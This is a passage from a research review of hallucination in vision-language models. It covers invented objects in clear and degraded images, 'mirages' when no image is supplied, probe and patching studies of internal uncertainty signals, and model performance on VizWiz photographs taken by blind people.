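Many of the errors follow familiar associations. PaliGemma reported a fireboat in pictures of water cannons, a ptarmigan (a mountain bird) on bare mountainsides and a cello beside sheet music. The adjusted drawings led to stranger errors, such as LLaVA-NeXT with the Vicuna language model reporting a dam in pictures of cartoon frogs, bare feet and a park bench. Augustin and colleagues suggest that the model that reported a leopard in pictures of beads may have learned the link from "leopard beads", which have a leopard pattern, although the beads in these pictures were a different type. These explanations are plausible, but the search doesn't test them.

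Rewording the question gives better evidence that the images contained enough information for a correct answer. PaliGemma said "yes" to all of its images under the original wording, but to only 31% of the same images when asked "Is … in the image?", which resembles a question from its training. Part of that drop could be a general shift towards "no". Fine-tuning PaliGemma on images from the search also raised its accuracy on DASH-B, a separate test built from the hardest images, from 56.4% to 68.0%, with small losses on other tasks.

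#### How far the errors carry over

The researchers then tested each model on the images that the other models had gotten wrong. The last column of the table gives results for ordinary photographs that do contain the object.

| Model | False reports on images that fooled other models | Correct reports of objects that were present |
|---|---|---|
| Prismatic with CLIP encoder | 60% | 83% |
| LLaVA-NeXT with Vicuna | 56% | 87% |
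| Prismatic with SigLIP encoder | 43% | 77% |
| PaliGemma | 35% | 81% |
| LLaVA-NeXT with Mistral | 31% | 83% |
| LLaVA-NeXT with Llama 3 | 31% | 81% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 19% | 85% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 18% | 85% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 11% | 80% |

The three LLaVA-NeXT models share an encoder design and training procedure but use different language models. On the images found for PaliGemma using text descriptions, the Vicuna version made false reports 49% of the time, the Mistral version 31% and the Llama version 26%. The two Prismatic models differ only in the encoder, and their error rates also differ, so both the language model and the encoder affect errors. A tendency to say "yes" explains some of these gaps, since models that make more false reports also tend to report more of the objects that are present. But it can't explain why Qwen2-VL made about a third as many false reports as LLaVA-NeXT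 with Vicuna while finding almost as many real objects.

These percentages don't measure everyday error rates, because every image had already caused an error in some other model. The models are also old. Still, GPT-4o-mini, which was not used in the search, wrongly reported the object in 23% of the DASH-B images that didn't contain it.

### New inventions in noisy pictures

In *EAZY*, Che, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model invents the same objects when the picture is degraded, which DASH does not show. They used LLaVA-1.5 and 200 photographs that reliably made it invent objects, with 284 invented objects in total. They added noise in steps until the pictures were hard to distinguish from pure noise. At each step, they sorted the invented objects into "stable" ones, which the model had already invented from the clean picture, and "new" ones. After 100 steps, the vast majority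 were new. The total number of invented objects fell as noise increased, which they attribute mainly to shorter descriptions.

In the clean pictures, something visible often prompted the model to invent an object. A microwave with a glass panel and white frame led it to name a television, a square black notebook led to a laptop, and a ball led to a baseball glove. For each invented object, the researchers blanked out the five of the picture's 576 image tokens (the converted patches) that the model attended to most when naming it. This removed 74% of the inventions. Noise destroys the same details, so it makes sense that it removes these errors too.

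The experiment therefore supports the view that a model's errors on clear images are a poor guide to what it will invent from degraded ones. But the researchers chose the photographs because the clean versions caused errors, so almost any disturbance would have removed some of those errors. They did not compare the noise with a harmless change, such as a slight crop, which might also have led the model to invent different things. The evidence also comes from a single model released in 2023.

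Che and colleagues also estimate what causes hallucinations. At 300 noise steps, 20% of the invented objects were stable. Of those, 43% remained when the researchers blanked out tokens in the clean picture, so they attribute 8.6% of hallucinations to the language prior (0.20 × 0.43) and 11.4% to other causes. They attribute the remaining 80% to "visual bias" because they assume that if an object disappears or changes when the picture changes, the picture was its main cause. This assumption is doubtful for the new objects, which appear when the picture holds less information, because that is when the language prior should matter most. The 80% figure is therefore weak evidence against a role for language priors.

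### Whether a treatment for one error helps with the other

In experiments by Ahmed and colleagues, training a model against one of the two errors did not reduce the other, as it might have if they shared a cause. After they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on LRV-Instruction, a dataset that teaches a model to reject false premises about valid images, such as a question about an object that is not there, its mirage rate rose from 45% to 74%. Training the model to decline blank and unrelated images left its accuracy on HallusionBench's questions about valid images and illusions roughly unchanged under the official grading, and lowered it under a scoring rule that the researchers had fixed in advance.

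Neither comparison is clean enough to show that the two errors are separate, although they appear to be. Fine-tuning on ordinary questions about valid images had raised the mirage rate to 96%, so the false-premise examples may have limited a rise that further training would have caused anyway. The datasets also differed in other ways, so it is impossible to be sure. The researchers did not report whether the false-premise training reduced invented objects in this model, so it isn't clear that the training worked even on the error it was meant to reduce.

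HallusionBench is an imperfect test of the reverse effect. It includes 178 questions without an image, which made up 80 of the 118 questions that the trained model declined. The training also taught the model when to decline, not how to read images more accurately, so there was little reason to expect better answers about illusions. Both comparisons used a single training run.

The results show that developers can't rely on one treatment to fix both problems. The two errors could still share a cause, since a model might need separate training to reject a false premise and to report a black frame even if the same tendency produced both errors. A stronger experiment would train four copies of one model, one on each treatment, one on both and one on ordinary questions alone, then measure both kinds of error in every copy.

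### One failure or two

Errors on clear and unclear images may share a cause in language priors. Wu and colleagues describe a watermelon with an orange rind, which a model may call green because watermelons usually are. The same expectation would produce the same answer if the model were shown a black frame. Under the additive formula that Barua and colleagues fitted, the two errors differ only in how much visual evidence the expectation outweighs, and a black frame provides none. The LLaVA-NeXT comparison is consistent with a shared cause, since changing only the language model changed how often the system misreported clear photographs.

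Asadi and colleagues argue that a mirage is a different kind of failure from an ordinary hallucination. In an ordinary hallucination, the model adds unsupported details within what they call a valid "epistemic frame", meaning that it is right about what input it has received. For example, it might invent a bench in a real photograph. In a mirage, the frame itself is false, because the model received no image but behaves as if it had, and bases the rest of the conversation on the imagined image.

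The answer in a mirage can therefore be correct. A model may name the right diagnosis for an X-ray it was never given, and its explanation may be coherent and medically sound. Checking the diagnosis against the patient's records would not reveal that the X-ray was missing. By contrast, if a caption mentions a bench that isn't in the photograph, comparing the two reveals the error. Asadi and colleagues point out that neither accuracy nor the model's written reasoning is proof that it used an image.

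Blurred photographs don't fit neatly into this division. If a model makes up the name on an illegible badge, the frame is valid, because the user did supply a picture of a badge. The error would then count as an ordinary hallucination, yet no model could have read the name. Whether the user supplied a relevant picture and whether that picture contains the answer are separate matters:

| Input | Shows the subject of the question | Contains the answer |
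|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph | Yes | Yes |
| Photograph with the needed detail illegible | Yes | No |
| Blank, absent or unrelated image | No | No |

The last column matters more to someone who needs to know what is on the badge, because it determines whether they should try another model or take another picture. A developer trying to catch failed uploads would care more about the middle column.

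The two positions are also at least partly compatible. The frame describes what is wrong with a reply, while the language prior is a proposed cause, and different errors can have the same cause. Asadi and colleagues hypothesise that models learn to ignore the image and rely on prior knowledge because that is the shortest route to a correct answer in training. This would also explain many errors on clear pictures. Their main evidence for a separate mechanism is that GPT-5.1 scored lower when told to guess. They acknowledge that they inferred the mechanism from such behaviour, and that testing it will require controlled training experiments and measurements inside the models.

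## Measurements inside the models: where the error arises and whether the model registers a bad image

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while it processes an input. To find out whether a model registers blur, for example, a researcher could run it on a thousand sharp and a thousand blurred photographs and save the activations $h$ from one layer each time. A linear probe then computes

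$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w^\top h + b),$$

where $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until the output matches the labels "sharp" and "blurred". If the probe also sorts new photographs correctly, that layer carries information about blur.

The model may not use that information. Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) showed this with activation patching in *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*. They took questions that a model answered correctly from a clear picture but wrongly from a blurred, noisy or dark version. They then reran the model on the damaged version, replacing the values at the image positions in one layer of the language model with those from the clear picture. At the first layer, this restored 92–100% of the lost answers. At the deepest layer they tested, it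 restored at most 1.2% in five models, yet probes on the image positions there kept 79–89% of their accuracy on clear pictures. By that depth, the model had already copied what it needed to the word positions, so the information still readable at the image positions no longer affected the answer.

The way labels are made can also inflate a probe's score. *Corrupted but Correct* (2026) trained a probe to predict how a model would respond to adversarial images, and reached an AUROC of 0.86. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The labels came from a loss computed on the same features the probe took as input, so the paper calls the result only suggestive.

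### Where the invented object comes from

One explanation for object hallucination is that the language model follows its language prior instead of the picture. *From Pixels to Tokens* (2024) proposed another hypothesis, that the encoder or projector passes on wrong or misleading features.

#### Evidence for the language prior

Sun, Atarashi and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, had LLaVA-1.5-7B caption a picture. They then fed it the same caption without the picture and compared its probabilities for each next word, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence

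$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac12 (P + Q).$$

Here $P$ and $Q$ are the probabilities with and without the picture, and the divergence is 0 when they are identical. The divergence was low for many words, particularly later in a sentence. However, the comparison covers only one picture, and the earlier words of a caption already carry information from it. After "a man on skis is going down a snowy", the word "slope" is likely with or without the image, but "man" and "skis" came from the image.

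Sun and colleagues' other main experiment is better evidence. They had LLaVA write 500 descriptions, then asked it, with the picture attached, whether each object it had mentioned was there. It said no about 10% of the time, and these answers usually agreed with separate object detectors. Since the model could reject some of its own inventions when shown the same picture, those errors probably arose while it was writing the descriptions. The experiment is weaker evidence about invented objects that the model went on to confirm.

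In 16,000 human-annotated captions, Sun and colleagues also found that errors cluster towards the end. This could be because models rely more on the prior as the text grows longer, or because they describe the large, obvious objects first and leave the difficult ones until last.

#### Evidence for the encoder and projector

Jing, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested the parts of LLaVA separately. They gave its language model a written list of the objects in each picture instead of the picture, and asked it the questions from POPE. They tested CLIP, LLaVA's image encoder, by having it match pictures to sentences such as "There is a dog in the image".

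| System | Random absent objects | Common absent objects | Absent objects that often appear with those present |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B with the picture | 87.4% | 86.6% | 85.1% |
| Its language model with the list | 100% | 100% | 99.7% |
| LLaVA-13B with the picture | 91.3% | 88.3% | 84.3% |
| Its language model with the list | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.3% |
| CLIP alone | 83.3% | 87.3% | 86.0% |

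Jing and colleagues conclude that the encoder or projector is the main cause of hallucination. But when the language model has a complete list of objects, it only has to check whether a word is on the list. The near-perfect scores show that it can set aside its prior when the evidence is explicit, but not what it does when the evidence is weak. It also did less well on harder questions about the relations between objects. The 7B model answered 63.2% of these correctly when it received the relations as text, compared with 67.6% from the picture.

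The projector seems to lose little information. A probe that sorted images into ImageNet categories was 72.0% accurate before the projector and 70.8% after it. Jing and colleagues instead suspect poor alignment between image and text features, because the projected features had a cosine similarity of only 0.03 to 0.06 with those of matching captions. The low similarity is hard to interpret, since LLaVA answers most POPE questions correctly from the same projected features.

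Bai, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Adaptively Constraining Information Flow*, suspect nearly the opposite fault, that projected features match particular words too closely. They compared each picture's features with every word vector in the language model's vocabulary and treated a sharp peak as overconfidence in irrelevant visual features. When captions with invented objects from MiniGPT-4 with a fine-tuned projector were grouped by their best match, the largest group scored at least 0.9 out of 1. That figure covers only captions with errors, though, and correct captions would show the same pattern if this projector produced sharp matches for every picture.

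AdaVIB retrains the projector with random noise added to its output, and adds more noise when the match is sharp. It reduced CHAIRs from 26.7% with ordinary fine-tuning to 18.4% on LLaVA-1.5, and from 19.3% to 16.2% on MiniGPT-4. Dropout, a standard technique that randomly zeroes some values during training, reduced LLaVA's rate to 22.7%, so about half of AdaVIB's gain on LLaVA may have little to do with overconfidence in particular.

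#### Why a successful repair doesn't identify the cause

The additive formula that Barua and colleagues fitted suggests the two explanations are less opposed than they seem. Suppose the picture contributes −0.5 to the log-odds of a keyboard and the prior contributes +0.8. The total is +0.3, so the model names a keyboard. An encoder that doubled the visual evidence would bring the total to −0.2, and halving the prior would bring it to −0.1. Either change removes the error, so AdaVIB's success at the projector doesn't prove that the error began there.

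In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) intervened in the language model instead. In five models, they added heavy noise to the image features, restored one component at a time to its normal value, and measured the effect on POPE answers. Between 26 and 48 components per model had effects that differed clearly between correct and hallucinated answers. Scaling down the components more active in hallucination reduced object hallucination by up to 76% and lowered accuracy by no more than 2 percentage points. This is causal evidence that the language model helps produce the error, but they examined only components after the encoder, so they could not have found a fault in the encoder.

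Liu and colleagues also report that the components that supported correct answers pushed the model towards the invented object when it was wrong. Some of that reversal results from the method, because restoring a component's normal value tends to move the model back towards its answer for the clean picture, which in those cases was wrong.

*Encoded but Unused* (2026) distinguishes visual evidence that a model never encoded from evidence that it encoded but failed to use. In two models and for three visual attributes, the main bottleneck was the failure to use encoded evidence. Together with the experiments by Sun and Liu and their colleagues, these results suggest that the language model is a large source of errors on clear pictures, though the encoder plainly causes some too.

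#### What carries over to unclear pictures

Most of this work used clear photographs. The language prior also plays a role when photographs are worse, and its influence should grow because they offer less evidence to outweigh it. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* cites work in which common kinds of image damage made CLIP's features for different pictures more alike, which would make it harder for the language model to tell them apart. It is unknown whether features from a blurred picture still match particular words sharply, as Bai and colleagues' explanation would require.

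Bhutani and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about damaged pictures. In four models, restoring the 12 to 23 most influential image tokens in the encoder recovered half as many answers as restoring all of them. Achieving the same result with randomly chosen tokens took four to fifteen times as many tokens. The damage that changes an answer can therefore be concentrated in a small part of the picture's representation. Restoring the image positions in the language model stopped recovering answers about 30% to 55% of the way through, depending on the model. The study used multiple-choice questions that the models had answered correctly from the clear picture, so it doesn't show how invented objects get into freely written captions.

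### Whether the model registers an unusable image

#### Picture quality

In *Lost in Read-out*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested whether five vision-language models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families can tell a good photograph from a poor one. They compared the models' judgments with human ratings of real photographs using rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The models' own choice between "good" and "poor" correlated with the ratings at 0.54 to 0.80. Probes in the middle of the encoder reached 0.90 to 0.92, and those on the last layer of the language model reached 0.84 to 0.91.

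Most of the loss therefore occurred when the model turned its final activations into a word. The models gave more weight to colourfulness and less to sharpness than people did. A probe on a randomly initialised copy of the smallest model's encoder reached only 0.56, so the labels alone could not explain the result.

To test whether the last step was at fault, Li and colleagues rewrote a single neuron in the last layer so that it passed the quality signal to the answer. This raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.80 for the smallest Qwen model and from 0.57 to 0.79 for Gemma. The experiment comes closest so far to showing that a model can register a poor image without reflecting this in its answer, because the researchers changed the answer as well as reading the activations.

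However, the edit made almost no difference when the question was "Is this a high-quality image?" On artificially distorted pictures, probes trained on real photographs did no better than the model's own answer, which matters because most blur experiments use artificial distortion. Retraining the edit on such distortions did help the smallest model (from 0.55 to 0.67), so a signal exists there, but apparently in a different form. Image quality also doesn't determine whether a question can be answered, since a grainy photograph of a medicine bottle may have a readable label and a beautiful one may show the wrong side of the bottle.

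#### The first word of the reply

An earlier study, *The First to Know* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), trained a linear probe to predict whether a question could be answered from its image. The probe used the scores that LLaVA-1.5-7B gave to all 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary just before choosing the first one. The images and questions came from VizWiz, a dataset of photographs and questions from blind people, in which some questions have no answer because the picture lacks the necessary detail.

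The probe separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.90. The model's own output reached 0.61 with the ordinary question and 0.75 when the researchers asked directly whether the question was answerable. The probe was 83% accurate, compared with 68% for labelling every question answerable. The probe's performance declined over the next few tokens of the reply, which Zhao and colleagues interpret as the model losing the information as it commits to an answer.

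Part of the signal may come from the dataset. A probe on CLIP's features for the picture and the question, with no language model involved, reached 0.86. A probe on the question alone reached 0.72, although nobody can tell from a question whether a photograph is blurred. Some kinds of question are unanswerable more often in VizWiz, and a probe can learn which ones.

Zhao and colleagues also used the probe to start the reply with an apology and let the model continue. When MiniGPT-4 received a question about green teddy bears that didn't match the picture, it continued the apology with the false explanation that no image had been provided. The model could continue a refusal convincingly without having identified what was wrong.

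#### Predicting errors before the reply

Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026) tried to predict hallucination before the model writes anything in *HALP*. They gave eight open models 10,000 picture questions from six benchmarks, and GPT-4 marked which answers contained a hallucination. They then trained small neural networks as probes at three places in each model. Averaged over the models, the AUROC was 0.69 for probes on the encoder's output, 0.69 for probes at the last image position in the language model's final layer, and 0.87 for probes at the last position of the question in that layer. Between the encoder and the end of the question, the AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.93 for Gemma 3 but fell from 0.68 to 0.61 for FastVLM.

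The late signal could reflect the model's uncertainty about the picture or the type of question. The average hallucination rate ranged from about 6% to 47% between subject areas, so much of a probe's score could come from differences between subjects. For questions about time and video, which had the highest rate, the AUROC was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. For general visual understanding it was 0.86, so differences between subjects cannot explain the whole score. None of the six benchmarks focuses on blurred or dark pictures.

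A probe with a high AUROC can also raise many false alarms. Suppose a model hallucinates on 100 of 1,000 questions. A typical probe with an AUROC of 0.87 could catch about 80 of those while wrongly flagging about 180 of the 900 good answers. If the model declined every flagged question, more than two-thirds of its refusals would be false abstentions.

#### Mirage Probes

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs that a model is ignoring a picture it has been given. They asked each question with and without its picture. They labelled the reply given with the picture "mirage-like" if both replies gave the same answer in similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if the reply given without the picture expressed uncertainty or said that the picture was necessary. They left out the remaining cases.

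These labels are a guess about what happened inside the model. A model that reads an X-ray carefully may reach the same answer it would have guessed without the image, and its reply would count as mirage-like. The study also used valid images, so it doesn't test whether a model registers a blank or blurred one.

The researchers had GPT-4o-mini write four paraphrases of each question so that the probes wouldn't learn the wording of particular questions. They then chose pairs of wordings about the same picture in which one led to a mirage-like reply and the other didn't. Only Ovis2.5-2B and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL produced enough usable pairs. The table shows the accuracy of probes trained on these pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The text classifier used only the words of the reply, and the difference probe used the change in activations when the picture was added.

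| Model | Benchmark | Linear probe | Text classifier | Difference probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B | VQA-RAD (radiology) | 75.0% | 61.9% | 97.4% |
| Ovis2.5-2B | MMMU-Pro | 65.0% | 57.7% | 90.8% |
| Ovis2.5-2B | MedXpertQA | 68.0% | 66.7% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | VQA-RAD | 72.0% | 59.1% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | MMMU-Pro | 57.8% | 54.8% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | MedXpertQA | 57.2% | 45.5% | 76.2% |

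The linear probe did clearly better than the text classifier on radiology, but in two other cases it led by three points or less. The difference probe's high scores are less impressive than they look, because its input is closely tied to its label. The label depends on whether the replies with and without the picture match, and the input is the difference between the activations from those two conditions, often averaged over the words of the reply. Matching replies would produce small differences almost automatically.

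Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that mirages come from two mechanisms. With textual biases, the model answers from the question alone. With spurious images, it builds false visual content internally and answers as if it had seen it. Their main evidence is that the probes worked best on radiology, where a GPT-5-mini check found that 98% of the mirage-like cases involved questions that need the picture. The share was 58% for MMMU-Pro and 50% for MedXpertQA. They also measured how much the question text helps a model with

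$$\mathrm{PHI}(Q) = \log p(a^* \mid Q) - \log p(a^* \mid Q_\varnothing),$$

where $a^*$ is the correct answer, $Q$ the question and $Q_\varnothing$ an empty prompt such as "What is the answer?" For Ovis, the average was −0.41 on the radiology questions, 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and 0.30 on MedXpertQA. The radiology questions therefore made the right answer less likely, so the text alone is a poor explanation for those mirages.

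That still doesn't show that the model forms a false image. It could answer a radiology question from a general association, such as a tendency to answer yes, without any internal picture. Ben-Levi and colleagues found no mirage signal in the encoder or projector, but comparing the two questions in a pair could not have revealed one. Both questions use the same picture, and these encoders process it without the question, so their output is the same for both. They call the two mechanisms a hypothesis and their evidence correlational.

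### Testing for an unspoken signal on blurred images

The claim that models have an internal signal of uncertainty that their replies don't express is well supported for judgments of photograph quality. It is plausible for unanswerable questions, though the signal may partly reflect the dataset. For objects invented from a blurred picture, the evidence is indirect and mixed. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that a model can give the same answer when the picture is damaged but assign it a lower probability, which looks like unexpressed uncertainty. But Hao and Floresca's medical model had low uncertainty for most of its wrong answers about blurred skin lesions. Abstention benchmarks such as MM-AQA can't test the claim because they score only the reply.

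An experiment that could settle it would combine methods that already exist:

1. Start with clear photographs and questions that the model answers correctly, then damage each photograph in steps. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) did this with a mix of blur, noise, compression and shrinking, and kept the first version that the model could no longer recognise. People should also judge which versions support an answer, since another model might still be able to read them.
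2. For each blurred photograph, ask one question that it still answers and one that it doesn't, such as which room it shows and how many glasses are on the table. Zhao and colleagues recommend pairs like this. A probe that measured only blur would then do no better than guessing.
3. Train a probe on the activations at the end of the question, before the model replies. Test it on new photographs and new questions, and on a different kind of damage, such as darkness.
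4. Strengthen the probe's signal inside the model when it is about to invent an answer, and check whether it now says that the picture is too blurred. Do the same with the answerable questions, because steering a model along a general refusal direction could make it decline those too.

*When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) already records output probabilities for matched clear and heavily blurred pictures to study refusals, but none of these studies carries out all four steps. If the probe failed at step 3, there would be no sign that the model registers the missing detail in a form that a simple probe can read. If the probe worked but step 4 changed nothing, the information would be present but unused, as at the image positions in the late layers that Bhutani and colleagues tested. The claim would hold for blurred pictures only if strengthening the signal made the model answer that the number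 of glasses was unclear and still identify the kitchen.

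## Photographs taken by blind people, and what users report

A sighted person usually notices a blurred photograph and takes another, but a blind person can't check the focus, the light or whether the label is in the frame. They also can't compare the photograph with the model's description. Blind users may therefore send unclear photographs without knowing it, and the model's mistakes about them are easy to miss. Tang, Abdolrahmani and colleagues (2025) observe in *Everyday Uncertainty* that blind people increasingly depend on generative AI for access to information, so the problem is probably growing.

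Pictures collected from the web are rarely blurry, dark or empty, because somebody thought each one worth uploading. *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (2021) notes that researchers who wanted unanswerable visual questions had to add them to their datasets on purpose. Its author knew of no collection of questions that sighted people had asked in a setting as natural as that of blind people asking about their own photographs. Photographs by blind people are thus the main source of naturally unclear images.

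### The VizWiz photographs

Most of this research uses pictures from VizWiz, a phone app released in May 2011. Users took a photograph, recorded a question about it and waited for an answer, usually from a person. Over four years the app collected 72,205 questions. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (Gurari, Li and colleagues, 2018) published 31,173 of them, each with ten new answers from paid crowdworkers. The workers could reply "unsuitable image" if the photograph was too poor (all white, all black or too blurry) and "unanswerable" if it didn't contain the answer. For 28.63% of the questions, at least half of the ten replies were one of these two. Examples include questions about the type of soup in a can, an expiry date and the temperature setting of an oven.

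The true share of unanswerable questions may be slightly higher. Before publication, reviewers removed 578 questions because someone might enhance their poor-quality images and reveal private information. If all 578 were unanswerable, including them would raise the share to about 30%.

In *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems*, Chiu, Zhao and Gurari (2020) asked five crowdworkers to list the flaws in each of 39,181 VizWiz photographs and say whether the content was recognisable. At least two of the five workers judged the content unrecognisable in 14.8% of the photographs.

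| Flaw | Share of all photographs | Share of those that were unrecognisable |
|---|---|---|
| Bad framing | 55.6% | about 19% |
| Blur | 41.0% | about 26% |
| Needs rotating | 17.5% | 8.3% |
| Too dark | 5.6% | just over 40% |
| Too bright | 5.3% | just over 40% |
| Something in the way, such as a finger | 3.6% | just over 40% |

The last column's figures for framing and blur come from applying Bayes' rule to the other shares that Chiu and colleagues give. A photograph can be labelled both as having no flaws and as badly framed, because two workers may find nothing wrong with it while two others object to its framing. This is why 55.6% of the photographs are labelled badly framed although only 51.6% are said to have a flaw.

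Darkness is rare but damaging. The most common flaw is bad framing, which artificial blur and darkness do not reproduce. Chiu and colleagues also ran five existing programs for scoring image quality on the photographs, and none could separate the recognisable ones from the rest. They suggest this is partly because artificial distortions differ from those in real photographs.

Many more questions were unanswerable than photographs were unrecognisable, because a clear photograph may not show what the user asks about. For example, a sharp picture of the front of a packet doesn't show the cooking instructions on the back. The two figures are based on different voting rules, so one shouldn't be subtracted from the other.

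These photographs have their own limits as test material. The people who took them used phone cameras from the early 2010s and expected a human to reply. The photographs have also been public for years, so newer models may have been trained on some of them.

### What models learned from the captions and answers

Gurari, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Captioning Images Taken by People Who Are Blind*, collected five captions for each of 39,181 photographs. The researchers told workers not to describe problems with image quality. If a photograph was too poor to describe, workers could press a button that filled in the sentence "Quality issues are too severe to recognize visual content."

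For 68.5% of the photographs, no worker pressed the button. One worker pressed it for 16.7%, two for 5.9%, three for 3.6%, four for 3.1% and all five for 2.2%. A majority pressed it for about 9% of the photographs, and at least two workers did for 14.8%, which is the source of Chiu and colleagues' figure. The fixed sentence accounts for roughly one in eight of the captions collected.

The researchers removed the workers' standard caption for unusable photographs from both training and evaluation so that the models would concentrate on new captions. As a result, no captioning model in the study learned to produce it. A photograph that four workers had given up on could still enter the training set with the fifth worker's description. The models were thus trained to describe whatever they received. A model that truthfully reported an unusable photograph would also have matched none of the reference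 captions used for scoring. On CIDEr, which measures resemblance to human captions, one of the best models scored 65.8 on photographs that all five workers had described and 42.7 on those that only one or two had.

Entries in a 2020 captioning challenge built on this dataset. *Image Captioning as an Assistive Technology* (2020) describes the winning entry and reports that a crucial part of the work was making the system robust to poor image quality and able to compensate for rotation. Reporting that a photograph was unusable was a separate problem.

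When Gurari and colleagues trained question-answering models in 2018, they kept "unanswerable" among the possible answers, and the models learned to use it. Three models trained only on questions about web pictures had an accuracy of 6–7% on VizWiz questions whose correct answer was "unanswerable". After training on VizWiz, accuracy on these questions was 77–81%. On ordinary questions (those not answered by yes, no or a number), accuracy rose only from about 14–16% to 26–29%. The paper doesn't report how often the trained models wrongly replied "unanswerable", so part of the gain may come from overusing a common answer. Still, the gain fits Kang, Wallace and colleagues' finding with text that a model can learn to decline if its training data contain that reply for the right inputs.

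Neither dataset trained models to describe what is visible in a partly legible photograph and say what isn't, which is usually the reply such a photograph needs. Caption writers had to either leave out quality problems or give up on describing the image, and answer writers had to give a brief phrase.

### Newer models on flawed product photographs

The more recent *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Morgan and colleagues, 2025) tests models from 2024 and 2025 on 1,859 VizWiz photographs, each of a single household product. Of these, 729 had no flaws and 1,130 had at least one flaw that four or five crowdworkers had noticed. Four researchers identified the products by hand and then checked every caption. A caption counted as correct only if it gave the product, brand and variety, because "a can of soda" is little help to someone who needs zero-sugar cola.

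| Model | No flaw | One flaw | Several flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 98.5% | 82.8% | 69.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.7% | 78.7% | 66.9% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 86.1% | 55.7% | 36.1% |
| Molmo 72B | 86.8% | 48.3% | 27.8% |

People could identify every one of these products, so the pictures contained the information the models missed. Much of the models' uncertainty was therefore epistemic, in the sense used earlier.

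Some of the wrong captions are invented. Shown a blurred can of light red kidney beans, Gemini described sliced strawberries in syrup, including a brand name and a picture of strawberries on the label, and Molmo described turkey chili. When a photograph of a pack of Sprite Zero cut off the brand name, the models guessed other familiar products from the blue packaging and the word "zero". GPT-4.1 named Dr Pepper, and the other three named Pepsi.

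However, the error rates include omissions as well as hallucinations. A caption that left out "chewy" for a box of chewy sweets counted as an error, just as the strawberry caption did. The prompt also included an instruction to avoid vague language, which may have made the models less likely to say that they couldn't read a label.

When photographs were both blurred and badly framed, GPT-4.1 identified more products than the separate effects of the two flaws would predict. Garg and colleagues fitted a formula for each model's log-odds of a correct caption. If the separate effects added up, GPT-4.1 would identify about 24% of the products in these photographs. With a term for the combination, the formula gives about 70%, close to the actual 71%. The researchers suggest that once a picture is poor enough, further flaws make little difference. Another possible explanation is that they kept only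 pictures in which people could still identify the product, which excluded the combinations of flaws that made it unrecognizable.

### Long answers to unanswerable questions

That selection leaves out the photographs that a model should decline to answer questions about. Huh, Xu and colleagues (2024) included them in *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People*, though the models they tested are now old. For 600 VizWiz questions, they collected replies of a sentence or more from six models and 20 people experienced in describing images. The original crowdworkers had marked 230 of the questions unanswerable. Huh, Xu and colleagues counted a reply as an abstention if at least one sentence said that the question couldn't be answered. In a second round, they prompted the models to abstain if, for example, the image was too blurry.

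The table gives abstention rates before and after that instruction. The rates for answerable questions are approximate, worked out from the published precision and recall.

| Source of the reply | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Abstained on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 82%, then 88% | 26%, then 36% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 42%, then 84% | 11%, then 29% |
| BLIP-2 | 16%, then 73% | 8%, then 31% |
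| LLaVA | 14%, then 74% | 2%, then 20% |
| Gemini | 14%, then 51% | 2%, then 17% |
| InstructBLIP | 10%, then 72% | 4%, then 40% |
| Human describers | 57% | 16% |

Without the instruction, four of the six models gave an answer to at least 84% of the unanswerable questions. The instruction helped all of them, at the price of many more false abstentions. LLaVA made the best trade: its decisions to answer or abstain were right 78% of the time, up from 66%. For GPT-4V, which already abstained often, the same figure fell from 77% to 73%. (The paper isn't consistent about GPT-4V. A separate breakdown of its sentences has it admitting failure on only 59% of the unanswerable questions, and on 38% of the answerable ones.)

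The labels are open to dispute. The human describers answered 99 of the 230 "unanswerable" questions and declined to answer 61 of the other 370, often because they didn't know the object. Huh and colleagues report that describers and crowdworkers agreed on 52% of the questions, but the agreement rate calculated from these counts is 73%. At either rate, some of the models' apparent errors are on questions where careful people disagree.

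In the better replies, the describers and GPT-4V often offered a tentative guess, for instance that the colour suggested a jar of pasta sauce, and added that the text wasn't legible enough to be sure. GPT-4V also often explained why it couldn't answer or suggested how to take a better picture. The study counts such hedged guesses as abstentions even though they are useful, so a high abstention rate doesn't mean that the replies were bare refusals.

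### Two weeks of everyday use

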